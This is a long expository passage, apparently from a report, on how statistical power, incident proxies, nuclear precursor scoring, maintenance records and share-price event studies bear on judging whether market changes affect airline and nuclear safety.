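| Airline | 1974–83 | 1979–88 | 1984–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1* |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1* | 5 | 5 |
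| D | 2* | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4* | 2* | 2* |
| F | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 1* | 6 |
| H | 3* | 8 | 8 |

An asterisk marks an airline with no passenger deaths in the decade. The FAA ordered these airlines by their number of flights.

A different airline ranked first in each decade, and each of the three ranked in the bottom half in the other two decades. Six of the eight airlines kept the same rank from the second decade to the third, but this is weak evidence of lasting differences because those decades share five years and some of the same crashes. The first and third decades share no years, and the correlation between their rankings is −0.57. Airlines that looked safe in one tended to look dangerous in the other, though with eight airlines a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

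USAir's poor safety record in 1987–96 may have been bad luck. It made 19% of the flights by the large established airlines but had 53% of their total *V*, and its death risk was about five times that of the others. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance that one of them had a share of *V* that large. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the others'. From 1997 to February 2000 it had no passenger deaths, while American Airlines, which had none on its domestic flights in 1987–96, had a fatal accident.

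A modest difference in safety between two airlines would be almost impossible to detect, so these rankings do not prove that all the airlines were equally safe. For the same reason, comparing the crash records of individual airlines cannot show whether a merger or a new competitor made one of them safer.

### Combining more accidents

Researchers can study more accidents by including those that killed nobody, covering more years or adding more countries. Each approach gives a more precise answer only if market structure affects the added accidents in the same way as the original ones.

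Rose combined fatal and nonfatal accidents in the 1990 study because fatal accidents alone were too rare for precise estimates and both types seemed likely to come from the same underlying process. This increased the sample from about 120 accidents to about 980, enough for an ideal before-and-after test to detect a 20% rise.

Adding nonfatal accidents can weaken a test for a safety effect if fatal and nonfatal accidents respond differently. Suppose deregulation raised fatal accidents by 50% and left nonfatal ones unchanged. In Rose's sample about 12% of accidents were fatal, so the total would rise by only 6%. A test using all accidents would need about 9,000 of them to detect this reliably, whereas a test using only fatal accidents would need about 190, which would occur among roughly 1,300 accidents of all kinds. Rose's results offer slight evidence of such a difference. A rise of 5 percentage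 points in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents but more than 15% fewer fatal ones, although the estimate for fatal accidents was less precise.

Barnett has criticized pooling fatal and nonfatal accidents because survival isn't just luck. Barnett and Wang found that major US airlines with higher rates of nonfatal accidents in 1990–96 had, if anything, lower death risks. The correlation was −0.29 for all nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious ones. This is weak evidence that nonfatal accident rates and death risks are unrelated, since there were only about ten major airlines and a few crashes determined their death risks. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant.

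A compromise is to include less serious events but give them less weight. Barnett's talk *Airlines as Baseball Players* weights each event by the average fraction of passengers who die in similar events. If 2% of the most dangerous runway errors led to a fatal collision involving one scheduled flight, and half of that flight's passengers died, each error would count as 0.01 of a crash with no survivors. Barnett and three students applied the method to about 5,000 US accidents and incidents from 1994 to 2008. For 1999, the actual death risk was 1 in 129 million flights, while the adjusted risk was 1 in 5.8 million. The adjusted figures are steadier, but they depend on judgments about which events are similar. They would also not reflect the added deaths if a change in market structure made the same kind of error deadlier.

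Covering more years works only if the underlying rate stays constant or follows a trend that the researcher can estimate. Worldwide, the risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 750,000 in 1978–87, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). If traffic were equal in both decades, about two-thirds of the deaths would come in the earlier one even if no government had changed its market, so the fair coin would be the wrong standard of comparison.

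The result can also depend on where the researcher divides the years. The death risk on large established US airlines rose from 1 in 10.5 million flights in 1977–86 to 1 in 6.5 million in 1987–96. When Barnett and Wang moved 1987 into the earlier period, the risk instead fell from 1 in 7 million to 1 in 10 million, because that year alone contributed almost a quarter of the total *V* for the 20 years. Neither change was larger than chance could explain, although the first looks like a delayed harm from deregulation.

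Including more countries gives a study more accidents to analyze without going further back in time. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?*, notes that only eight of more than four billion airline passengers died in air accidents in 2017. Because such totals vary widely from year to year, Barnett used worldwide data for a decade. But in a study of market structure, more countries help only if their markets differ or changed at different times, and if other influences on safety do not vary in the same way.

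Those influences can be very large. In 1987–96, domestic jet flights in developing countries had 16 times the death risk of those in richer democracies, according to Barnett and Wang. The developing countries had a *V* of 25.6 in 12 million flights, compared with 9.3 in 73 million for the richer democracies. Most of the crashes in a worldwide study would therefore come from the countries with the fewest flights. On routes between the two groups of countries, airlines from both had the same death risk, about 1 in 600,000, which suggests that local flying conditions explain much of the gap. If poorer countries also tended to have fewer competing airlines, a simple comparison across countries would make the effects of those conditions look like effects of concentration.

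## Incidents and near-misses as substitutes for accidents

Airlines have few accidents, even counting nonfatal ones, so researchers who want more data turn to incidents. They especially use *near-misses*, which are incidents that could easily have become accidents, such as an airliner passing 100 feet from a helicopter.

An identity connects incidents to catastrophes:

catastrophes per year = incidents per year × chance that an incident escalates

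Suppose a market change cuts incidents by 30% but doubles the chance that each one escalates. The catastrophe rate then rises by 40%, since 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Even a 43% rise in the chance of escalation would cancel the benefit of fewer incidents, since 0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1. Such a rise could be detected only from the catastrophes that occur, and detecting even a doubling of the chance would take roughly 70 of them.

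### When an incident count is a good proxy

A count of incidents can stand in for the catastrophe rate if three conditions hold. First, incidents and catastrophes must share enough causes that a market change which affects one also affects the other. Worker injuries did not meet this condition at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005 after a tower was overfilled with fuel. Measures that prevent common injuries, such as better handrails, do not prevent overfilling. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions.

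The chance that an incident escalates into a catastrophe must also stay constant. This chance is an average over many kinds of incident, so it can change with the mix of incidents even if no single kind becomes more dangerous. Suppose airlines have 900 minor faults a year, of which one in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe, and 100 flight-control failures, of which one in 1,000 does. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109 a year. If a market change cuts minor faults to 600 but raises flight-control failures to 130, total incidents fall by 27% while expected catastrophes rise by 25%, to 0.136 a year.

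Finally, incidents can substitute for accidents only if firms report a constant share of them. Firms compile most of these records themselves, whether about aircraft, reactors or AI systems, and the share they report can change unintentionally. In the mid-1980s, new software began to report automatically when two aircraft came too close on controllers' screens. Rose notes that this appeared to increase the number of reported near midair collisions regardless of how many actually occurred. A change in reporting can even reverse the apparent trend. If an airline's true number of incidents falls by 20% but the share it reports rises from half to three-quarters, its reported incidents rise by 20%.

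### The gain in precision

When these conditions hold, studying incidents instead of accidents saves a great deal of time. Reliably detecting a 20% rise takes about 950 events. Rose's sample had 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures. At those rates, it would take about 290 million departures to observe that many accidents, but only about 10 million to observe that many incidents.

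Rose's accident data had suggested that profits mattered more for the safety of small airlines than of large ones, but could not confirm it. Rose therefore repeated the analysis, again with year and carrier effects, using the incidents that 26 airlines reported to the FAA in 1981–86.

| Airlines | Coefficient on profit margin, accidents 1957–86 (standard error) | Coefficient on profit margin, reported incidents 1981–86 (standard error) | Change in reported incidents if margin rises 5 points |
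|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.777 (0.943) | −4.187 (0.462) | −19% |
| Medium | −1.803 (0.637) | −2.719 (0.160) | −13% |
| Large | −0.685 (0.580) | 0.730 (0.138) | +4% |

Six years of incidents gave much smaller standard errors than 30 years of accidents. They also confirmed the difference between the groups. If profits had the same effect on all three, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 200. These standard errors assume that incident reports follow the Poisson model. If reports come in bursts, for example after an inspection, the true standard errors are larger.

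The incident data support the accident results for small and medium airlines. Large airlines show the opposite pattern, with more incidents reported after more profitable years. The coefficient is more than five times its standard error, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Higher profits either made large airlines less safe or led them to report more of the incidents that occurred.

### Safer, or less willing to report?

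Rose could not separate how often incidents happened from how often airlines reported them, but argues that this problem probably does not explain the findings for small and medium airlines. If airlines in financial trouble conceal more of their incidents, reports will undercount incidents in bad years, and the estimate will understate the true link between low profits and incidents. This is plausible, but if inspectors watch struggling airlines more closely, those airlines' records may become more complete, which would make the estimate too large.

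International flights show how badly underreporting can distort incident data. In Rose's basic accident model, they had a 35% higher accident rate than domestic flights, but in the incident model they had only 1–5% as many reported incidents. If both results were accurate, international flights would have 27 to 135 times as many accidents per incident as domestic flights. It is far more likely that the FAA never learned of many incidents abroad. Rose thinks the agency had less information about events outside US airspace.

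French nuclear power offers a cleaner test of reporting because the utility EDF owned all 58 reactors. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) examines the local commissions that monitor each plant and inform the public about it. A 2006 law made the commissions compulsory but did not set their budgets, which ranged from about €5,000 a year to more than €190,000. The poorest could barely afford two meetings a year with the plant's managers, while richer ones hired independent experts and publicized the results.

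Managers must report events significant for safety to the national regulator. In 234 reactor-years from 2008 to 2015, they reported an average of about 13 per reactor per year. Reactors whose commissions had budgets above €100,000 averaged 10.6, and those whose commissions had budgets below €50,000 averaged 13.5. This comparison cannot establish the effect of the budgets, because a local government might change its commission's budget in response to the plant's record.

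Bizet and colleagues therefore looked for budget changes that had nothing to do with the plant. French local governments often misforecast their annual revenues, and they may adjust what they give the commission once they learn the size of the error. Bizet and colleagues used only the differences in budgets that these errors predict, a method called *instrumental variables*, and found that larger budgets led to more reports. When they compared each reactor with itself over time, an extra €1,000 a year raised reports by about 1%, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Without that restriction, the estimated effect was about half as large but more precise.

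The estimated effect of the commissions' budgets on reports depends heavily on the method. An ordinary regression in a later draft by Bizet and colleagues gave a slightly negative effect, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier analysis by Bizet, in *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, found that larger budgets led to significantly fewer reports. The positive effect is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that forecasting errors affect reports only through the commissions' budgets.

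More reports could mean that the plants had become more dangerous or that the managers had become more open. To find out, Bizet and colleagues examined events that managers cannot hide, such as automatic shutdowns, which immediately stop a reactor's output of electricity. They found no significant change in these shutdowns or in the output lost to unplanned maintenance and stoppages. They concluded that monitoring had made managers report more fully but not take noticeably more care.

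One of their results fits this conclusion badly. Unplanned uses of a reactor's safeguard systems, which are also hard to hide, fell by 0.028 per reactor per year for each extra €1,000 for the local commission. Bizet and colleagues call this effect small, but the average reactor had only 0.21 such events a year. At that rate, another €7,500 would eliminate them, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model works poorly for rare events. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, 2020), which uses records going back to 1978, again found a significant improvement in reporting and little or no direct effect on safety.

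A merger or sale that drew public attention to a plant could raise its reported incidents in the same way. Researchers can reduce this risk by counting only events that firms cannot hide, as Hausman did with automatic shutdowns at US reactors. This makes the sample smaller. In the French data, automatic shutdowns were only about 6% of all reported events.

Differences in reported incidents can still reflect real differences in safety. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that US nuclear plants farther from the NRC's regional office have more safety incidents and employees who are less well trained for emergencies. More lenient reporting at distant plants would not explain the extra incidents, because it would lower the number recorded. If distance makes it easier to leave events out, the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

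### Heinrich's ratio

Even if every incident were reported, incident counts would be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe unless incidents escalated at a steady rate. The best-known estimate of such a rate comes from Herbert Heinrich of the American insurer Travelers, who wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle and infer that cutting the events at the bottom will proportionally cut the injuries at the top.

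The ratio of incidents to fatal accidents does not by itself show that halving the incidents would halve the fatal accidents. Any industry in which serious events are rarer than minor ones has a ratio of this kind. Rose's airlines had roughly 240 reported incidents for every fatal accident, if the share of accidents that were fatal was the same in the 1980s as over the whole 30 years. The airlines might halve their incidents by eliminating faults that were never likely to kill anyone, which would leave the number of fatal accidents almost unchanged.

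Heinrich's ratio was also about accidents of the same kind. Someone who slips on a wet floor may get a bruise or a broken hip, depending largely on luck, and mopping the floor should prevent both. Predicting explosions from the number of slips requires a much larger inference.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) supports a modest version of the idea that minor events predict serious ones. It used records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that a death was more likely at sites with a larger number of less serious injuries. Mining deaths are frequent enough to test this, and many have the same causes as mining injuries. Neither is true of reactor meltdowns, so the finding offers only weak support for using minor events to predict them.

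### Incidents and deaths on US airlines

The airline evidence is less favorable. Barnett's negative correlations between nonfatal accidents and death risk on major US airlines belong to a set of four, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* gives for January 1990 to March 1996:

| Events per 100,000 flights | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
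| Nonfatal accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious nonfatal accidents | −0.34 |

The correlation is also negative for incidents, and it becomes more negative as the events become more serious, even though serious events should resemble fatal crashes more closely. The FAA warns readers not to take the result literally.

With only about ten major airlines, the 95% confidence interval for the incident correlation runs from about −0.69 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong positive relationship. The differences among the four correlations are much too small to interpret.

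The rarity of fatal crashes weakens the test further. Suppose ten airlines had an average of one expected fatal crash each over the period, and the standard deviation of their true rates was 30% of that average. Chance would contribute a variance of 1 to the number of crashes, and real differences in safety only 0.3² = 0.09. Even a perfect measure of each airline's danger would have a correlation of only 0.3/√1.09 ≈ 0.29 with the number of crashes. In a sample of ten airlines, the correlation would be −0.10 or lower about 15% of the time for this perfect measure, compared with about 40% for a measure unrelated to danger. Barnett's result for incidents is therefore evidence against using them as a proxy, but not strong evidence.

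Two other studies that the FAA describes had similar results. In 1988 the consulting firm GRA found no relationship between incident rates and accident rates among major, national and regional airlines. In 1990 the FAA found that airports with more traffic had more near midair collisions, but it found no statistically significant relationship between near collisions and actual ones. Rose notes that midair collisions make up only a small fraction of airline accidents, so the FAA's study probably had little power to detect a relationship.

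### Weighting events by the chance of core damage

Barnett's adjusted death risk gave more weight to more dangerous incidents. The NRC has done something similar for reactors since 1979, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). A review committee had urged the agency in 1978 to make more use of operating data, and an inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania repeated the advice. The resulting Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core.

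The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plant owners must report certain events to the NRC. The Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discards about 85% of them. For the remaining events, an NRC analyst can use a computer model of the plant that includes the sequences of failures leading to core damage and the probability of each failure. The analyst changes the model to match what went wrong, considers what the crew could have done to recover, and recalculates the chance of core damage.

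The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines two forms of the calculation. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment failures. If equipment was not working but no disturbance occurred, the analyst calculates how much this increased the chance of core damage while it lasted.

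For example, imagine a plant that loses outside power once every 25 years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If neither starts, the crew has a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the core is damaged. Assuming that the generators fail independently, the probability of core damage after a loss of outside power is

- 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004 with both generators in service
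- 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 with one out of order.

If the plant loses outside power while one generator is out of order, the event scores 0.002, or 1 in 500. If the generator is out of order for three months but outside power never fails, the score is 0.04 × 0.25 × (0.002 − 0.00004) ≈ 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. A simple count would treat these events equally, although the first was about 100 times as dangerous as the second.

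The NRC generally calls an event a *precursor* if it scores at least 1 in a million, with a higher threshold for some disturbances. An *important* precursor scores at least 1 in 10,000, and a *significant* one at least 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. The damage and possible faults in the emergency cooling equipment together scored 6 in 1,000. A count of unplanned shutdowns would not have included these hidden defects.

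The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows how few reported events qualify as precursors. Of 165 event reports issued in 2024, 24 passed the screening and nine of those proved to be precursors. The NRC added a tenth found in an inspection. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC classed two of them as important and none as significant. Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025, which would include any significant precursors, lists no events at commercial nuclear plants.

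Weighting makes the record more relevant to catastrophes but also less precise. The two important precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. On average, each carried as much risk as 67 of the others. If the two were about equally serious, the ten-year total would vary by chance roughly as much as a count of five events. Comparing two such decades would be like the earlier comparison of ten airline crashes, in which a researcher would miss a doubling of the rate about nine times in ten.

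The NRC found no statistically significant trend over the decade in either the number of precursors or their total risk. It takes the lack of an increase as a sign that plant owners' safety programs and its own oversight are working. The data are too sparse to strongly support that conclusion. If the rate of precursors had risen by half between the first five years and the last five, a comparison of the two periods would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase.

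Comparisons over longer periods are also difficult because the NRC has changed its methods. Since 1988 it has excluded routine shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed. It began to include earthquake risk for all faulty equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, but most of its plant models still omit internal fires and floods. A study comparing reactors before and after a change in the electricity market would have to recalculate the risk of older events with the newer methods.

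The scores also depend on the plant models. Suppose a new owner cuts training and crews become slower to restore power. If the crew's chance of failure in the invented plant rose from 10% to 20%, every power loss would be twice as dangerous. The NRC's score would reflect this only if its analysts noticed the change and revised the model. Precursor analysis therefore accounts well for differences between types of incident, but may miss changes in how well people respond to them.

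### Near-misses and learning

Firms also respond to their incidents, which makes the relationship between incidents and later accidents harder to interpret. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used a Poisson model to study US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

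Learning from incidents could hide a real link between incidents and accidents. If an engine fire leads an airline to repair its whole fleet, a year with many incidents will be followed by a year with few accidents. A researcher might then find no correlation, or a negative one, even though the fire was a warning of real danger. If a less alarming near-miss leads to no repairs, the danger remains.

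A collision in Washington, D.C., shows how long a danger can remain after repeated warnings. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transportation accidents, then examined records of earlier flights. Its preliminary report, from March 2025, covered 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024:

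- An airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day.
- They came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times, or about twice a month.

The NTSB also found that nearby helicopters had set off cockpit alarms for evasive action at least once a month since 2011. In January 2026 it concluded that the FAA had helped cause the collision by placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and by failing to review such routes and the available data.

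Here the near-misses and the catastrophe had the same cause, so the near-misses were a valid warning. The FAA's failure to find a link between near collisions and real ones in 1990 therefore does not prove that near collisions carry no information. A national total could easily have hidden this danger, which came from one helicopter route at one airport.

It is much harder to say how strong the warning was. One collision against 85 very close encounters suggests a rate of about one collision per 85 such encounters, but with a single collision, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 15. Even this range is probably too high, because the NTSB examined this airport after a collision there. An unbiased estimate would have to include other airports, which may have had just as many close encounters and no collision.

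The Washington records would also be a poor guide to the effect of airline competition. Airlines do not design helicopter routes or direct air traffic, and Rose notes that controllers' errors play a larger part in incidents than in accidents. If deregulation had led an airline to move flights from a quieter airport to Reagan National, the airline would probably have had more near-misses, even with pilots and mechanics as careful as before.

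## Evidence from maintenance, accident causes and financial penalties

If competition makes flying more dangerous by squeezing safety budgets, it does so in steps. Airlines cut back on maintenance or training, aircraft then fail more often or crews make more mistakes, and some of those failures and mistakes lead to incidents or accidents. Researchers can look for each step separately, and they can detect smaller changes in the early steps because these happen far more often than crashes. But from evidence about one step, they can learn little about the next and nothing about accidents that happen without it.

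A second causal chain may counteract the first. An airline loses customers and share value after a crash, and the prospect of that loss may keep its managers careful.

### Engine overhauls

In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, Kennet (1993) examined whether airlines cut maintenance after deregulation and whether engines then failed more often. The data covered 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines between 1964 and 1988, with hundreds of shop visits and roughly 100 in-flight shutdowns. After deregulation, the airlines flew their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls, but shutdowns did not become more likely. Deregulation made little or no difference to shutdowns of the JT9D, an engine used on the Boeing 747, while shutdowns of the JT8D became significantly less likely.

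Kennet suggests that airlines timed their overhauls better and perhaps did better work at each one. Some of the earlier overhauls may have done harm. The NRC's 2001 case studies cite later research suggesting that less frequent maintenance can reduce engine failures, because every shop visit can introduce a fault.

In *A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (Kennet 1994), an airline weighs the cost of an engine overhaul against the expected cost of delaying it and risking a failure. Kennet found that this model fit engine histories after deregulation but not before. One explanation is that regulated airlines overhauled their engines more often than was worthwhile for them.

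A simplified version of the trade-off shows when such cost-cutting is safe. Suppose an overhaul costs *C*, a shutdown costs the airline *F*, and the chance of a shutdown in any hour is *a* times the number of hours since the last overhaul. An airline that overhauls its engines every *T* hours has an average cost per hour of

*C*/*T* + *FaT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*Fa*)). If the airline bore only a quarter of the full cost of a shutdown, it would wait twice as long between overhauls and have twice as many shutdowns per hour. Cost-cutting is therefore reassuring only when a failure costs the airline about as much as it costs society as a whole. Most engine shutdowns probably meet this condition, since they mainly lead to a diverted flight and a repair bill, but a fault that could kill 200 people may not.

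The finding on shutdowns is also less precise than it looks. The NRC's case studies argue that Kennet's data had enough statistical power because they revealed a significant change for the JT8D. But a test can detect a large fall in one engine's failures and still miss a moderate rise in another's. If a total of 100 shutdowns came from equal amounts of flying before and after deregulation, even an ideal test would detect a 50% rise only about half the time. The engines in the sample were also already in service well before 1978, so the sample cannot show how airlines treated the engines they bought later.

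Unlike engine failures, corrosion can go unnoticed for years. The NRC's case studies cite a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that linked the growth of aircraft leasing to less treatment of corrosion.

Spending figures cover more of the aircraft but are harder to interpret. The president of the machinists' union complained that maintenance had fallen from 8.85% of airlines' budgets to 7.6% in 1980–84. The fall could reflect neglect, greater efficiency or faster growth in other costs. Staff cuts at the large airlines also don't necessarily mean less maintenance across the industry. Card (1986), in *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics*, estimated that deregulation moved 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs from the large established airlines to smaller ones.

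Maintenance records can also be false. The FAA fined Eastern Airlines $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985–86, and prosecutors later charged supervisors and other employees with falsifying maintenance records. Eastern admitted in 1991 that some of the charges were true. Investigators attributed no accidents to the violations, so accident counts would not have revealed them. But Eastern's financial weakness and labor disputes began before deregulation, so it is hard to blame the violations on the new competition alone.

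### What started the accident

If airlines had neglected maintenance to a dangerous degree, more accidents should have begun with equipment failure. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, looked for this by sorting the accidents of established US airlines on domestic scheduled flights into eight categories:

| Main contributing factor | Accidents per million departures, 1970–78 | Accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | Change |
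|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private and other general aviation aircraft | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

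Comparing accidents by cause is a better test than the total alone, because deregulation could hardly have affected the weather. If airlines had skimped on safety, accidents from causes under their control should have fallen less than the others. But accidents from equipment failure fell the most, and those from pilot error fell about as much as those from weather. Rose interprets the figures as a relative improvement in the causes that airlines control.

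There is fairly strong evidence against a large increase in maintenance-related accidents, but weaker evidence that they fell more than other accidents. The rates imply that equipment failure caused about 58 accidents in the first period and 12 in the second. Other accidents fell from about 149 to 55. The second period was shorter and had fewer departures, so this was a 47% fall per departure. If the underlying rate of equipment failures had fallen by the same percentage, chance would still produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. Better aircraft would also reduce equipment failures more than other accidents, with or without deregulation.

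The results also depend on judgment, because most accidents have several causes. Oster and Zorn called their choices "admittedly subjective" but aimed to apply the same rules throughout. They chose equipment failure whenever a malfunction started the events that led to the accident, even if other factors were important. They usually chose weather over pilot error, even when a perfect response by the pilot would have prevented the accident. The NTSB often blamed the crew in such cases.

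Applying the same rules every year makes the trends more comparable but can still hide a change. Suppose airlines hired less experienced pilots who coped badly with storms. Under Oster and Zorn's rules, many of the extra accidents would count as weather accidents, and the pilot-error rate might not rise.

Classifying an accident as pilot error can hide any contribution from the airline's expansion after deregulation. In January 1982, an Air Florida aircraft crashed after taking off from Washington in snow and ice. Oster and Zorn's rules treat an accident caused by taking off in bad weather as pilot error. But the NTSB's report also named the crew's limited training and experience in winter jet operations as contributing factors. The journalist John Nance found that nobody at Air Florida had been responsible for pilot training in 1979, when the airline was expanding.

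A few unresolved cases could also change the comparison. Oster and Zorn put nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 under "other" because the NTSB had not yet published its findings. If five of them involved established airlines and were caused by equipment failure, the fall in equipment-failure accidents would be 59%, compared with 52% for all other accidents.

The period after 1985 looks worse. The NRC's case studies report that the share of newly hired pilots with fewer than 2,000 hours of flying rose from 1% to 13% at the major airlines between 1983 and 1986, and from 9% to 29% at regional airlines. In a later book, Oster and colleagues found that the rate of pilot-error accidents in 1986–88 was twice that of 1979–85, though still lower than before deregulation. The timing fits the theory that rapid growth had left airlines short of experienced pilots. But the 1979–85 rate is based on only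 about six accidents, so chance could easily account for much of the increase.

Morrison and Winston found that pilots who had accidents in 1976–86 were at least as experienced as those who had them in 1965–75. This comparison does not show whether inexperience raised the risk of an accident, because it leaves out the experience of pilots who had no accidents.

### What a crash costs the airline

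Economists usually measure the penalty for a crash with an *event study*. They compare the change in a company's share price after the crash with the change they would expect from movements in the wider market. The difference estimates how much future profit investors expect the company to lose because of the crash.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) studied 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, so most of this loss must come from later effects, such as higher premiums and fewer customers.

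Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22–31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums accounted for about $10 million of this. After the other crashes, the fall was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines at fault. Rose points out that the difference between the two groups is too small to rule out that investors reacted equally to both.

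Evidence on passengers is weaker. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes in 1960–77. After a crash in 1978–85, the airline involved lost an estimated 10–15% of one month's normal traffic, spread over four months, but this estimate, based on 13 crashes, was marginally statistically significant at best. If the difference between the periods is real, deregulation may have given airlines an extra reason to avoid crashes, because passengers could more easily switch to a rival. But rivals should then have gained passengers, and they found little sign of that.

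The size of the lost demand is also uncertain. Rose calculates that the lost demand implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million in 1990 dollars, far more than the fall in share value. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the revenue loss at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The crashes with the largest estimated revenue losses also did not produce the largest falls in share value.

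These studies measure what a crash costs an airline but do not test whether that cost makes managers more careful. Rose explains why a small reaction to a crash is ambiguous. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so a single crash may give them little reason to think the airline is less safe than before. They might still abandon an airline caught neglecting safety, and fear of this might be why few airlines neglect it. But passengers would also react weakly if they paid no attention to safety records. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein are more pessimistic. They attribute the share price movements to short-term trading and conclude that these movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

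A regulator's actions may have caused the largest financial penalty in this research. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which made the aircraft, lost about 10% of its share value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the company's shares roughly followed the market. A third of passengers on the routes studied avoided the DC-10 for the first two weeks, but most of this effect had disappeared within eight weeks. Rose suggests that in 1979 investors may have been reacting more to the FAA's actions than to any loss of reputation.

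Even a reliable penalty for ordinary crashes need not deter a disaster. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*

*S* is the probability that the flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) is the cost of prevention, and *D* is the damage from a crash that the airline itself must bear. The sum of prevention cost and expected crash damage is lowest where the marginal cost of prevention, *e*′(*S*), equals *D*. Savage argues that an airline has little reason to spend much beyond this point because passengers would not notice if it were safer than its rivals.

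Limited liability caps *D* at the company's value. A 1.3% fall in share value can grow at most 77-fold before the shares are worthless, but the harm from an accident has no such limit.

Imagine a company worth $2 billion that is considering two precautions, each costing $5 million a year:

- The first cuts the annual chance of a $300 million crash by 2 percentage points. It saves the company an expected $6 million a year, so the company buys it.
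- The second cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. It saves society an expected $10 million a year but the company only $200,000, so the company does not buy it.

This company would have a good record on ordinary crashes while neglecting the second precaution, whose benefit to society is twice its cost. Heavier penalties for ordinary crashes would not change that decision.

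Customers cannot correct this problem if most victims are not customers. Moses and Savage note that aviation accidents can harm people who live under flight paths. These people may never have bought a ticket from the airline, so they cannot punish it by switching to another airline.

### Mergers, downsizing and contractors

Changes inside a company may affect safety long before they show up in engine shutdowns, accidents or share prices. To find such changes, Bier and colleagues used published research, interviews for the NRC's case studies, and safety audits of British nuclear sites. They found that US airlines and railroads generally had better safety records after deregulation. In Britain, competition led nuclear managers to pay closer attention to equipment reliability and compliance with the rules. But Bier and colleagues also found adverse effects on safety in all three industries.

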